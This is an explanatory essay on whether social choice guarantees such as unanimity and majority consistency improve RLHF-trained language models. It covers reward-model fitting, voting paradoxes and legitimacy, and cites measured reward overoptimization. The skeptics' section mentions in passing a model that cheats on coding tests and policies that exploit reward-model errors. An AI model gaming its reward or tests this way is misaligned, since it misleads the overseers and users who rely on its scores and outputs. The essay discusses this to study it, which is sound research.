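# Do the guarantees of social choice theory matter for aligning AI models in practice?

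## Training on human preferences and the guarantees of social choice theory

Companies that build AI chatbots train their language models partly on people's judgments of which response is better, and people disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, offers guarantees for combining these judgments, for example that if everyone prefers one response to another, it will rank higher. Researchers dispute whether securing these guarantees would make the models noticeably better, or whether careless judgments, badly fitted models and vague instructions do so much more damage that the method of combining judgments hardly matters.

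*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines disagreement in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, each compared by four raters (the people who judge responses for training). Raters disagreed about the better response in about 39% of the pairs, not counting pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. One prompt that divided them was "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One response was that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, and the other began to list acceptable ways.

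Raters may split like this because somebody read too quickly, or because they hold different views about animals or about how far a chatbot should go along with a request. OpenAI writes that people judging responses to the value-sensitive prompts in its dataset weigh competing values, such as caution against helpfulness. Whatever the cause, the developer ends up with one model that has to answer the question about the pet.

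### How comparisons become a trained model

The standard method for training on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. For each prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its response is a random draw from that distribution, which researchers call a policy.

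The developer first collects comparisons. For each prompt, the developer samples two or more responses from a model, shows them to a rater, and records which one the rater prefers. If raters rank more than two responses, developers often split the ranking into pairs.

Next the developer fits a reward model, a function *r* that gives each response to a prompt a single score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

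P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing. To find the scores, the developer adds up a loss over all recorded comparisons, where W is the response the rater chose and L the one the rater rejected:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(r(W) − r(L))))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the total if the response the rater chose scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters to minimize the total, which is the same as choosing the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

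Suppose four raters compare A and B, and three choose A. Taken by itself, this pair has its smallest loss when A's score leads B's by log 3, or about 1.1, the lead at which the formula predicts a 75% chance that a rater chooses A. The fitted scores are the same whether everyone agrees that A is better but errs a quarter of the time, or a quarter of people sincerely prefer B. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the usual practice assumes the first case, treating raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Many developers also replace the individual votes with the majority's choice before fitting, which discards the three-to-one split.

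The last step trains the policy to score well. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the model it started from. The developer looks for the π that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one; it is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two policies separate. Without the penalty the policy would put all its probability on whatever the reward model happens to score highest, including text unlike anything a rater ever saw. The number β sets the balance, with a large β meaning a weak penalty.

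For a fixed prompt, this problem has an exact solution if the policy can take any form. Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability in the three-to-one vote, then with β = 1 the trained model gives A three times as often as B, matching the raters. With β = 5, the ratio becomes 3 to the fifth power, or 243 to 1, and B almost disappears. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors in combining judgments that look minor in the scores can grow large in this way. A minority view can also nearly vanish from the model's responses even when the reward scores recorded it accurately, so the model's behavior can differ from the raters' judgments even before the choice of voting rule is considered.

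### Voters, options and axioms

In social choice theory, each voter in a fixed group ranks a fixed set of options from best to worst. Together, these rankings form a profile. An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a collective ranking or a winner. Theorists used to study one rule at a time. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have them.

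These properties are called axioms, which is a little misleading. Arrow took them to be "value judgments", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that they are not meant as indubitable truths, like the axioms of geometry. Someone with different values, or a different decision to make, can reject one without contradiction.

Majority voting on each pair of options looks like the natural rule, and three voters are enough to break it:

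| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three voters rank three options. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer another. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

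Arrow proved that the trouble is not special to majority voting. The theorem concerns rules whose input is a complete ranking from each member of a finite group, with ties allowed and with no information about how strongly anyone feels. It imposes five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule returns a result for every possible profile of rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
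- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the result places x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences the result follows in every profile, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.

If there are more than two options, no rule satisfies all five.

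Arrow's impossibility result depends largely on its restriction to rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Economists who followed Amartya Sen in allowing comparisons of welfare between people found rules that meet the corresponding versions of Arrow's conditions, including the utilitarian rule, which ranks options by total welfare.

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved a companion result about rules that pick a winner. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a winner they truly prefer by submitting a false ranking. The theorem covers rules that accept every possible profile of rankings, always name exactly one winner, and have at least three options that can each win under some profile. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which the same voter always gets their favorite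 among the options that can win.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* shows how such a lie works. It uses the Borda rule, which ranks options by how often voters, taken all together, prefer them to the other options. In practice one hands out points: with four options, a voter's favorite gets 4, the next 3, then 2, then 1. Fifteen people vote:

| | One voter | Six voters | Eight voters |
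|---|---|---|---|
| Best | y | x | z |
| Second | x | z | x |
| Third | z | w | y |
| Worst | w | y | w |

Option z wins with 52 points, ahead of x with 51. The single voter in the left-hand column prefers x to z and can make x win by submitting the ranking x, y, w, z instead, which raises x to 52 points and lowers z to 51. Every voter still ranks x and z in the same order as before, but the collective order of the two has flipped, so the example also shows a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

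The Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, is immune to this particular lie. Option z beats x by eight votes to seven and beats both of the others, before the false ballot and after it. That makes z a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option. (By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the Copeland rule, with some way of breaking ties, must be open to a lie in some other profile.)

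Two of the three guarantees that recur in the research on language models are unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality or Arrow's weak Pareto condition, requires the rule to rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if an available ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns it. The Borda rule satisfies unanimity but not pairwise majority consistency. When the false ballot is included, the ranking z, x, y, w agrees with the majority on every pair, but the Borda rule returns x, z, y, w.

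Distortion measures how much satisfaction a method can lose. It is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average the method achieves, across all patterns of satisfaction that could have produced the recorded choices. Suppose 51 people out of 100 prefer A to B. They may hardly care, rating A at 0.6 and B at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 49 rate A at 0 and B at 1. Average satisfaction is then about 0.31 with A and 0.75 with B. A method that follows the majority picks A and loses more than half of the achievable satisfaction, because the votes don't record how strongly people prefer one option to the other. Its distortion is therefore at least 2.4.

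### How training differs from an election

A reward model resembles a voting system because it combines many people's preferences into a single score for each response. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe how the two differ.

| | Election | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list of candidates | All possible prompts and responses, of which raters see a sample |
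| Input | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every candidate | A sample of raters, not always representative, who each compare a few responses |
| Result | One winner, or a short list of winners | A score for any response, including those nobody has judged |
| Evaluation | Axioms or distortion, for these voters and these candidates | Accuracy of the reward model, or quality of the policy, over all prompts and responses |

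The row on options hides a practical problem, since a language model usually generates the options used in training. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the starting model hardly ever produces the religious reply, raters can't choose it and the data don't record that preference. Testing 21 models on everyday prompts, they found that a set of four independently drawn responses included one leaning toward traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. When they asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. An AI judge classified the responses, with some error, but the gap is wide. Social choice guarantees do not address this source of failure,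 because an aggregation rule can only select from the responses it is given.

The comparisons are also sparse. HH, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, holds 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters. PRISM, a dataset built to capture a broader public, holds 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 raters. In both, only one person judged each prompt, so there is no majority on that prompt for a reward model to match or contradict. Community Alignment, a dataset released by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, which makes it possible to check whether a reward model agrees with the majority. OpenAI came closer to a real ballot in a 2025 public consultation, where each participant ranked four responses to a prompt.

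When there are only two responses to choose between, the Borda rule, the Copeland rule and a plain majority vote all agree, no cycle can form, and Arrow's theorem does not apply. The rules can disagree in preference training because the trained model chooses from an enormous range of responses and a single function has to score them all.

Halpern and colleagues describe this as a problem of generalizing from judged responses to new ones, from the developer's prompts to those users will write, and from the raters to a wider population. They add that people interact with the policy, not the reward model. A reward model can satisfy an axiom while the policy trained on it does not.

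Arrow's impossibility result still applies when a rule uses only some of the comparisons, because such a rule is equivalent to one that receives complete ballots and ignores part of each. Of Arrow's five conditions, standard reward learning gives up independence. Its numerical scores always produce a ranking, and under idealized conditions that ranking matches the one given by the Borda rule, which violates independence. The positive guarantees are less robust. The proof that the Borda rule respects unanimity assumes that every comparison is available and that each option's score can be adjusted without changing the others, but a reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters.

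Dai and Fleisig therefore rewrite the axioms for scores. Their version of unanimity covers the whole population, including people who never rated anything. If everyone values one response above another by more than some margin, the scores must differ by more than that margin too, even for responses that no rater has seen. Their version of Condorcet consistency, the requirement to respect majorities, replaces the number of people who prefer each response with the average strength of preference across the population. Among the 100 people above, a majority prefers A, but the average preference favors B by a wide margin, so the rewritten axiom would require the reward model to score B above A, as the minority prefers. When a paper reports that a method meets or violates a Condorcet axiom, readers may need to check which version was used.

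They drop other requirements. A rule against ties makes little sense when the aim is not to name a winner, and they consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are so many options and the outcome is a scoring function. They still think it worthwhile to look for new axioms suited to preference training, because axioms set out basic requirements for democratic decisions and apply where no answer is obviously correct. They also divide preference training into two problems, generalizing from people's preferences to new responses and deciding how to combine those preferences. They observe that RLHF research up to 2024 had focused almost exclusively on generalizing.

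### When a guarantee binds

Whether that neglect was a mistake depends on how much harm it does. In optimization theory, a constraint is binding if relaxing it would improve the result. A bakery with flour for 100 loaves a day and oven time for 60 will bake 60. Oven time is the binding constraint, since more of it would mean more bread. The flour limit is real but not binding, because another sack of flour would change nothing.

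Many things limit the quality of a trained model. Raters get tired, and a Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, cautions that the quality of their labels may fall over a long session. The reward model scores responses inaccurately when they are unlike those it was trained on, the instructions to raters don't cover every case, and the responses being compared may all be similar. The aggregation rule is another limit. A social choice guarantee is binding in practice if securing it would noticeably improve a trained model compared with spending the same effort on other errors. This definition breaks down into two tests.

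**Does the violation occur on realistic data?** The theorems show that a troublesome profile exists, but not how often one occurs, which depends on what people disagree about. Suppose raters differ only over length, and each has a favorite length and likes a response less the further its length is from that favorite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities can never cycle when preferences have this shape, and that with an odd number of voters the median voter's favorite is a Condorcet winner. Majorities can cycle when people disagree over faith, politics and tone all at once. Measuring how often violations occur requires several real raters to judge the same responses to the kinds of prompts that users write, rather than invented profiles. A guarantee may also fail to settle a hard case. If four raters split two against two over the pet question, there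 is no unanimous view and no majority, so a rule can give either answer without violating any guarantee.

Repairing a violation may not improve the model, because a violation can be common and still harmless. In the election with fifteen voters, the Borda rule overruled an eight-to-seven majority and chose an option that every voter ranked first or second, so it is hard to see who was badly served. A violation can also be rare but affect prompts with serious consequences. The cleanest evidence would come from training two models on the same comparisons, changing only the aggregation rule, and measuring which one people are more satisfied with. A rule that needs ten raters per prompt also has to improve the model more than other uses of the same money, such as collecting ten times as many prompts.

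Not everyone would accept these tests. Halpern and colleagues think unanimity is worth studying even though perfect agreement is unlikely in practice, because a method that overrides it ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus. On that view, a violation suggests an underlying defect, and a developer should want to know the cause even if violations are rare. This argument has some merit, but a defect that serious ought to do measurable damage somewhere, and the second test would detect it. Someone might also value a guarantee as a matter of fairness, whatever its effect on the model's answers. No experiment can answer that objection, since Arrow's axioms were value judgments to begin with. But a developer deciding what to fix first still needs to know whether the guarantee makes a difference in practice.

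## The case that alignment needs principled aggregation

Defenders of social choice theory mostly start from the observation that a developer who trains one model on many people's judgments has already adopted an aggregation rule, whether or not anyone examined it. Few start from measured damage. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) made this case in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They list questions that every RLHF project has to settle: who judges the responses, which criteria they apply, how the developer combines their judgments, and how those judgments relate to what people actually prefer. They expect that settling these questions deliberately would make the system fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to improve the feedback on questions of fact, because a varied group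 is less likely to miss something important.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

To fit a reward model, the developer adjusts numbers until they predict what raters chose. Under idealized conditions, the resulting scores match the ranking from the Borda count, a voting rule, even though the process doesn't look much like an election. The proof takes only a few lines. Its central equation appeared in the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and Halpern and colleagues give a version for language models.

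Suppose a developer has one prompt and a finite list of responses, and knows the exact share p(y, z) of the population that prefers y to z for every pair of responses. Suppose also that each response can receive any score, whatever the others receive, and that the developer draws pairs at random from the list. The Borda score of y is then the average of p(y, z) over random draws of z, with p(y, y) counted as one half.

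On average, a comparison of y and z adds this much to the Bradley–Terry loss:

p(y, z) × log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) + p(z, y) × log(1 + e^(−(r(z) − r(y))))

Write q(y, z) for the chance, according to the fitted scores, that a rater prefers y to z. If the developer raises r(y) slightly, the first term falls at the rate p(y, z) × (1 − q(y, z)) and the second rises at the rate p(z, y) × q(y, z). Because p(y, z) and p(z, y) add up to one, the net rate of change is

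q(y, z) − p(y, z)

which is the model's prediction minus the true share. At the minimum no small change in r(y) can reduce the loss, so these differences must average to zero over all the responses that y might meet:

average over z of q(y, z) = average over z of p(y, z) = Borda score of y

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, since z always comes from the same list. So of any two responses, the one with the higher fitted score also has the higher Borda score. The proof works only if the loss has a minimum at finite scores, which it lacks if, for instance, everyone prefers one response to all the others.

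The equation also shows what kind of mistake the model can make. Training gets each response's average win rate right and leaves the model free to be wrong about particular pairs. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons (five against green and two against blue), blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so the Borda rule puts red first. Yet three of the five prefer blue to red, and three of the five prefer blue to green. Solving the equation for this group gives the following fit:

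| | People who prefer the first color | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

Red's two percentages add up to 140 in both columns, as the equation requires. But the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer red to blue, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct it. If the starting model gives the three colors equal probability and β is 5, the trained model answers "red" between four and five times as often as "blue". Including green causes this result. If green is removed from the list, the same five people choose blue by three votes to two, although none of them has changed their mind about red and blue.

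It is less clear whether red is a bad answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and want a rule that returns blue. But everybody ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favors broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, and they note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. The defenders argue that, whoever is right, the choice of a loss function settled a dispute between compromise and majority rule, and nobody had to defend the answer.

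A developer can also reverse the answer without meaning to. Suppose that, before fitting, the developer replaces the five votes on each pair with the majority's label, as many do to remove noise. Now blue beats both rivals outright and red beats green. Every p(y, z) between different colors is 1 or 0, so a color's average support depends only on how many rivals it beats. That is the Copeland rule, and it ranks blue first with two wins, red second with one, and green last. (Strictly speaking, this loss has no finite minimum, because widening the gaps between the scores always reduces it a little further. A developer who starts from equal scores and stops early, or who penalizes large scores, still gets blue on top.)

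So a step that looks like data cleaning has changed both the voting rule and the winner. This is probably the best evidence for the defenders' complaint, though it applies only where several raters judge the same pair, which isn't the case in some widely used datasets.

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the aggregation rule explicit. In one design, a jury of raters ranks the responses to each prompt, a chosen rule merges their rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. The developer then simulates a large group of raters who resemble the affected population and combines their predicted ratings by a stated formula. Simulating raters could correct for an unrepresentative pool, but it relies on a model's predictions of what people think. They also sketch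 a version without preference fine-tuning, in which the system holds a simulated vote for each prompt.

### Disagreement without an agreed answer

If raters are all estimating the same fact, a good rule is one that finds the fact, and statistics may be a better guide than voting theory. Disagreements about values are harder to treat this way. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that we should look for a fair way to choose principles that people could accept while still disagreeing about morality, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if such a theory exists, people who found it could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live, which John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism.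 Building the theory into a powerful technology anyway would impose it on people who reject it.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, apply this to the common aim that a chatbot should be helpful, honest and harmless. They find that it gives too little guidance when several parties have a stake in what the system does. They also think its usual justification is the wrong kind, because it neglects the need to justify the system to the people it affects. They propose instead aligning models with principles that come out of fair processes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes such principles as setting out the scope of each party's claims. For example, a user who asks how to discipline a pet has some claim to a useful answer, and other people may have a claim that chatbots not teach cruelty.

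A developer can tell people whose view lost that the procedure gave their view its due weight, but not that the model is simply correct. Axioms specify what due weight means. Anonymity, for example, requires that the result stay the same if two people swap ballots, so no one's vote counts for more than anyone else's. A developer who doesn't know which rule the training applied can't offer this assurance. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes the general strategy, in which advocates of democratic methods try to supply a political justification for a system's values because uncertainty about what is right removes the obvious one.

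This fits awkwardly with the promise of more accurate feedback. That promise usually rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, it is already about 98%. As Steingrüber and Baum point out, real voters seldom meet these conditions, and the theorem assumes that there is a fact to be right about. A defender of aggregation can apply the theorem to whether a chatbot's historical claim is true, and the legitimacy argument to whether a chatbot should joke about religion, but it is much harder to apply both arguments to the same question.

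Gabriel also gives social choice theory only qualified support. Adding up people's views is just one of three approaches in the 2020 paper, and Gabriel raises Arrow's theorem and the inconsistency of individual preferences as obstacles to it. Within that approach, Gabriel sees more promise in discussing and voting on high-level principles than in continuously combining preferences. The other two approaches are to look for principles that people with different outlooks already share, such as human rights, and to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society.

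*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the veil in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their position more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and were more likely to stand by their choice on reflection. Greater attention to fairness explained the pattern, while political orientation and attitudes to risk did not. The conditions under which people vote can therefore change the outcome before any aggregation rule applies. The standard axioms don't address this, because they take each person's ranking as given.

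### What a single score does to a minority

In the earlier example of the user struggling with a loss, suppose 60% of people prefer the secular reply and 40% the religious one. If the starting model gives the two replies equal probability, training with β at 5 reduces the religious reply's probability to about 12%, and training with β at 10 reduces it to less than 2%. Collecting more data makes the estimate of the minority's size more precise, with the typical error falling from about five percentage points with 100 raters to half a point with 10,000, but the model still rarely gives the reply that 40% of people prefer.

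Stephen Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that "when preferences differ, the majority wins, potentially disadvantaging under-represented groups". Schuster and Kilov (2025) discuss this passage in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. Halpern and colleagues add that comparisons don't record strength of feeling, so a population that is indifferent and one that is split evenly between strong opposing views both produce a fifty-fifty result.

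This argument is sound, but it doesn't support the same remedies as the five-color-voters example. With only two replies to choose from, the usual rules all agree, and here they pick the secular one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, a method that picks a reply at random, with probabilities set so that no other set of probabilities would beat them by majority on average. Here it would pick the secular reply every time, leaving the religious minority worse off than under the RLHF model with β at 5. Someone who wants both to respect majorities and to protect minorities has to say which comes first.

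A different kind of output helps the 40%. Conitzer and colleagues suggest rules that choose several responses that together represent the voters, and a reply that lists these as typical answers. They also discuss choosing replies at random and building more than one AI system. Halpern and colleagues survey ways of training a separate reward model for each segment of the population. They also describe a method that doesn't sort people into segments, but fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the recorded split. The developer can then show the user several answers, pick the model that fits the user's stated preference, or draw one at random.

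These options also have drawbacks. Separate systems may divide people unnecessarily or conflict with one another, and a model that adapts to each user may show people only views they already hold.

### From an unavoidable rule to a choice of axioms

A critic could accept that some aggregation rule is unavoidable and still doubt that axioms should select it. Conitzer and colleagues themselves give an example that shows the difficulty. Twenty-three people rank three options:

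| | 4 voters | 4 voters | 9 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | A | B | C | C |
| Middle | B | C | C | A | B |
| Worst | C | B | A | B | A |

The Borda rule ranks the options C, B, A. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first-place rankings and then counts again, ranks them A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which follows the majority on each pair and drops the narrowest majority if they form a cycle, ranks them B, C, A. Each option wins under one of the three methods. Each method also has desirable properties, so a developer who knows all the theorems still has to decide which properties matter most.

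That does make the dispute easier to have, because most people can say whether they think a unanimous preference should prevail, and very few have an opinion about a logistic loss. But the theorems don't determine which values people should hold. Maura-Rivero and colleagues come closest to deriving a rule from axioms. They want the majority's favorite to win where there is one and irrelevant options to make no difference, and they cite a result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only randomized rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions. Anyone who shares their premises has good reason to accept the conclusion, but someone who thought red was a decent compromise for the five people has already rejected a premise and can treat the same derivation as a reason to avoid maximal lotteries.

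Conitzer and colleagues are more cautious about which axioms to adopt. They observe that a guarantee against people voting under several names is vital for an online poll but pointless at a faculty meeting where everyone raises a hand. They also ask whether preference training should require anonymity, since a developer might want to give more weight to experienced raters. On this approach, people have to judge case by case which axioms apply.

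Defenders of the axioms have a good argument that choosing between aggregation rules by their results also requires an aggregation rule. Suppose a developer trains a model under each rule to see which one people like better. If a majority slightly prefers one model and a minority strongly prefers the other, the developer has to decide whether to count votes or weigh satisfaction. Reporting average satisfaction means choosing the second.

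This reply has limits. If nearly every group is happier with one of the models, any reasonable standard will favor it. If people can't tell the models apart, the choice of rule hardly matters, even though developers have to make it. They also have to choose a random seed, and few people think that choice needs a theory. The theorem about Borda scores shows that a rule is present, but not that a different rule would produce a noticeably different chatbot, particularly since real reward models don't score each response independently.

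### Whether axioms make a result legitimate

Schuster and Kilov, philosophers at the Australian National University, raise the more basic objection that RLHF would fail to produce democratically legitimate decisions even if every affected person took part. They first make the argument about simple crowdsourcing, where a system learns directly from many people's moral judgments, and then extend it to RLHF.

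Their example is a public divided over whether a history of substance abuse should affect someone's place on the waiting list for an organ. In a referendum, people could debate a stated policy, vote on it, and see how the votes decided the matter. The losers would have a political reason to accept the outcome. Suppose instead that people judge thousands of invented transplant cases, and a system learns a policy from their answers. The participants can't discuss the policy or know what they are voting for, because it doesn't exist until training ends. Even afterwards, they can't trace how their answers affected it. Someone could reasonably refuse to consent to this way of making decisions. Replacing the Borda rule with one that satisfies better axioms wouldn't change this, so satisfying better axioms is not sufficient for legitimacy.

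They don't seem to be necessary either. Public health officials restrict smoking and car designers decide which safety features to leave out, and people mostly accept these decisions even though nobody voted on them. Schuster and Kilov argue that people accept them because the officials and designers answer, at least indirectly, to democratic institutions and can give reasonable justifications that others can contest. They recommend putting less effort into involving people in training and more into making AI systems accountable to the people they make decisions about.

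The raters must also be representative, which no aggregation rule can ensure by itself. If they all come from one part of society, even a unanimous vote is little evidence of what everyone else values. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest borrowing the methods used to select citizens' assemblies or letting the affected people elect representatives. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that agreeing on a fair procedure settles whose values count but doesn't remove other sources of misalignment.

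Steingrüber and Baum think that Schuster and Kilov are criticizing the wrong thing. They argue that RLHF is a technique for getting values into a model and was never meant to decide what those values should be. The public could decide democratically what the training data should contain, and developers could then use RLHF to carry out the decision. This is a fair correction, but it answers only part of the objection. Schuster and Kilov imagine citizens who vote for principles to guide a system that advises judges on sentences, and the system then recommends long prison terms for minor drug offenses. The citizens approved the principles but could not have foreseen how training would turn them into sentencing recommendations. The reply also helps defenders of axioms less than they might want, because it moves the search for legitimacy away from the reward model.

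Steingrüber and Baum also argue that any democratic method rests on assumptions that some of the affected people may reasonably reject, such as that votes should be equal or that discussion should include everyone. A vote to justify the voting rules would need rules of its own. Methods based on deliberation or consent face this problem as much as those based on axioms.

How much legitimacy a model needs may depend on whether people have alternatives to it. Steingrüber and Baum argue that an assistant that refuses to buy meat isn't coercing its owner as long as another assistant will buy it or the owner can easily go to the shop. The refusal becomes coercive if that assistant is the standard way to shop. So part of the remedy may be to prevent monopolies and to keep models from all holding the same values. Gabriel also allows that legitimacy may not be a concern for less powerful systems but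 may become necessary for those that make decisions at a national or international scale.

The defenders' best reply to Schuster and Kilov is that people can't contest a rule that nobody has written down. Conitzer and colleagues call for transparency and accountability in how developers combine judgments, and for legal and political research alongside the mathematics. A patient who loses a place on the waiting list could then find out whether the developer had averaged the raters' judgments or kept only the majority's, and object. This is a good reason to publish the rule, which would take a developer very little effort, but a weaker reason to prefer one rule to another. The patient would also still need someone with the authority to hear the complaint.

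## The case that other errors matter more

Skeptics think effort should go where the error is largest, and that most error enters before or after the developer combines people's judgments. They accept that training combines judgments and that some ways of doing so may be fairer than others. But a developer could satisfy every axiom, publish the aggregation rule, and still release a model that cheats on coding tests. Raters work from vague instructions and see only part of what a model did. Then the reward model misjudges responses, the policy exploits those mistakes, and what the model learned on the training prompts fails to carry over to new ones.

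Few people defend this position at length, and it is mostly implicit in what researchers choose to work on. Shallow Review's *Aligned to who?* estimated that 5 to 15 full-time researchers work on technical ways to take the plurality of human values seriously. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) put the number working on evaluations, which test what trained models can do and tend to do, at more than 100. These are rough figures from different years, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) reports that only about two hours were spent on each entry. Headcounts also show where attention goes rather than where the error is, so a defender of social choice could read the same numbers as a sign of neglect.

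Some people come closer to stating the view. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, calls social choice for alignment one of the "rabbit holes I used to spend more time in". Lambert co-wrote the paper by Conitzer and colleagues, so the remark comes from someone who has worked on the subject, but it describes how Lambert spends time and isn't an argument. The same lecture calls the nature of preferences the lasting problem of RLHF. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, identifies supervision as the central unsolved problem, because current techniques rely on human judgment and, once models are superhuman, "humans won't be able to reliably supervise them". If that is right, a better way of aggregating human judgments would not make them reliable.

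### Optimizing an imperfect score

Researchers have measured reward-model error more carefully than the other errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked how true quality changes as a policy is trained to score higher on a reward model. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model.

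They optimized in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Under both methods the small model's score kept going up, while the gold score rose, flattened out and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization. For best-of-*n*, the gain in gold score closely followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

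where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. The number α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the d inside the brackets.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values). The gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives a gain of only 0.66. Choosing the best of 24 million gives no gain over the original model, even though the score the developer sees is higher than ever. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to 60,000.

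The shortfall has two causes. The first is luck. If the score is true quality plus random error, and both vary equally, only half of any apparent gain is real. This wastes effort, but it can't make quality fall. The second cause, which does make quality fall, is responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

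This experiment gives the skeptics considerable support, because the gold model was in effect a single, perfectly consistent rater. There were no conflicting preferences to aggregate, and quality still fell. But the experiment can't show how much damage disagreement does, because it didn't include any. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that their setup doesn't capture the gap between what people label as better and what they actually want.

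More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a newer version of the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true quality each could deliver. That quality grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

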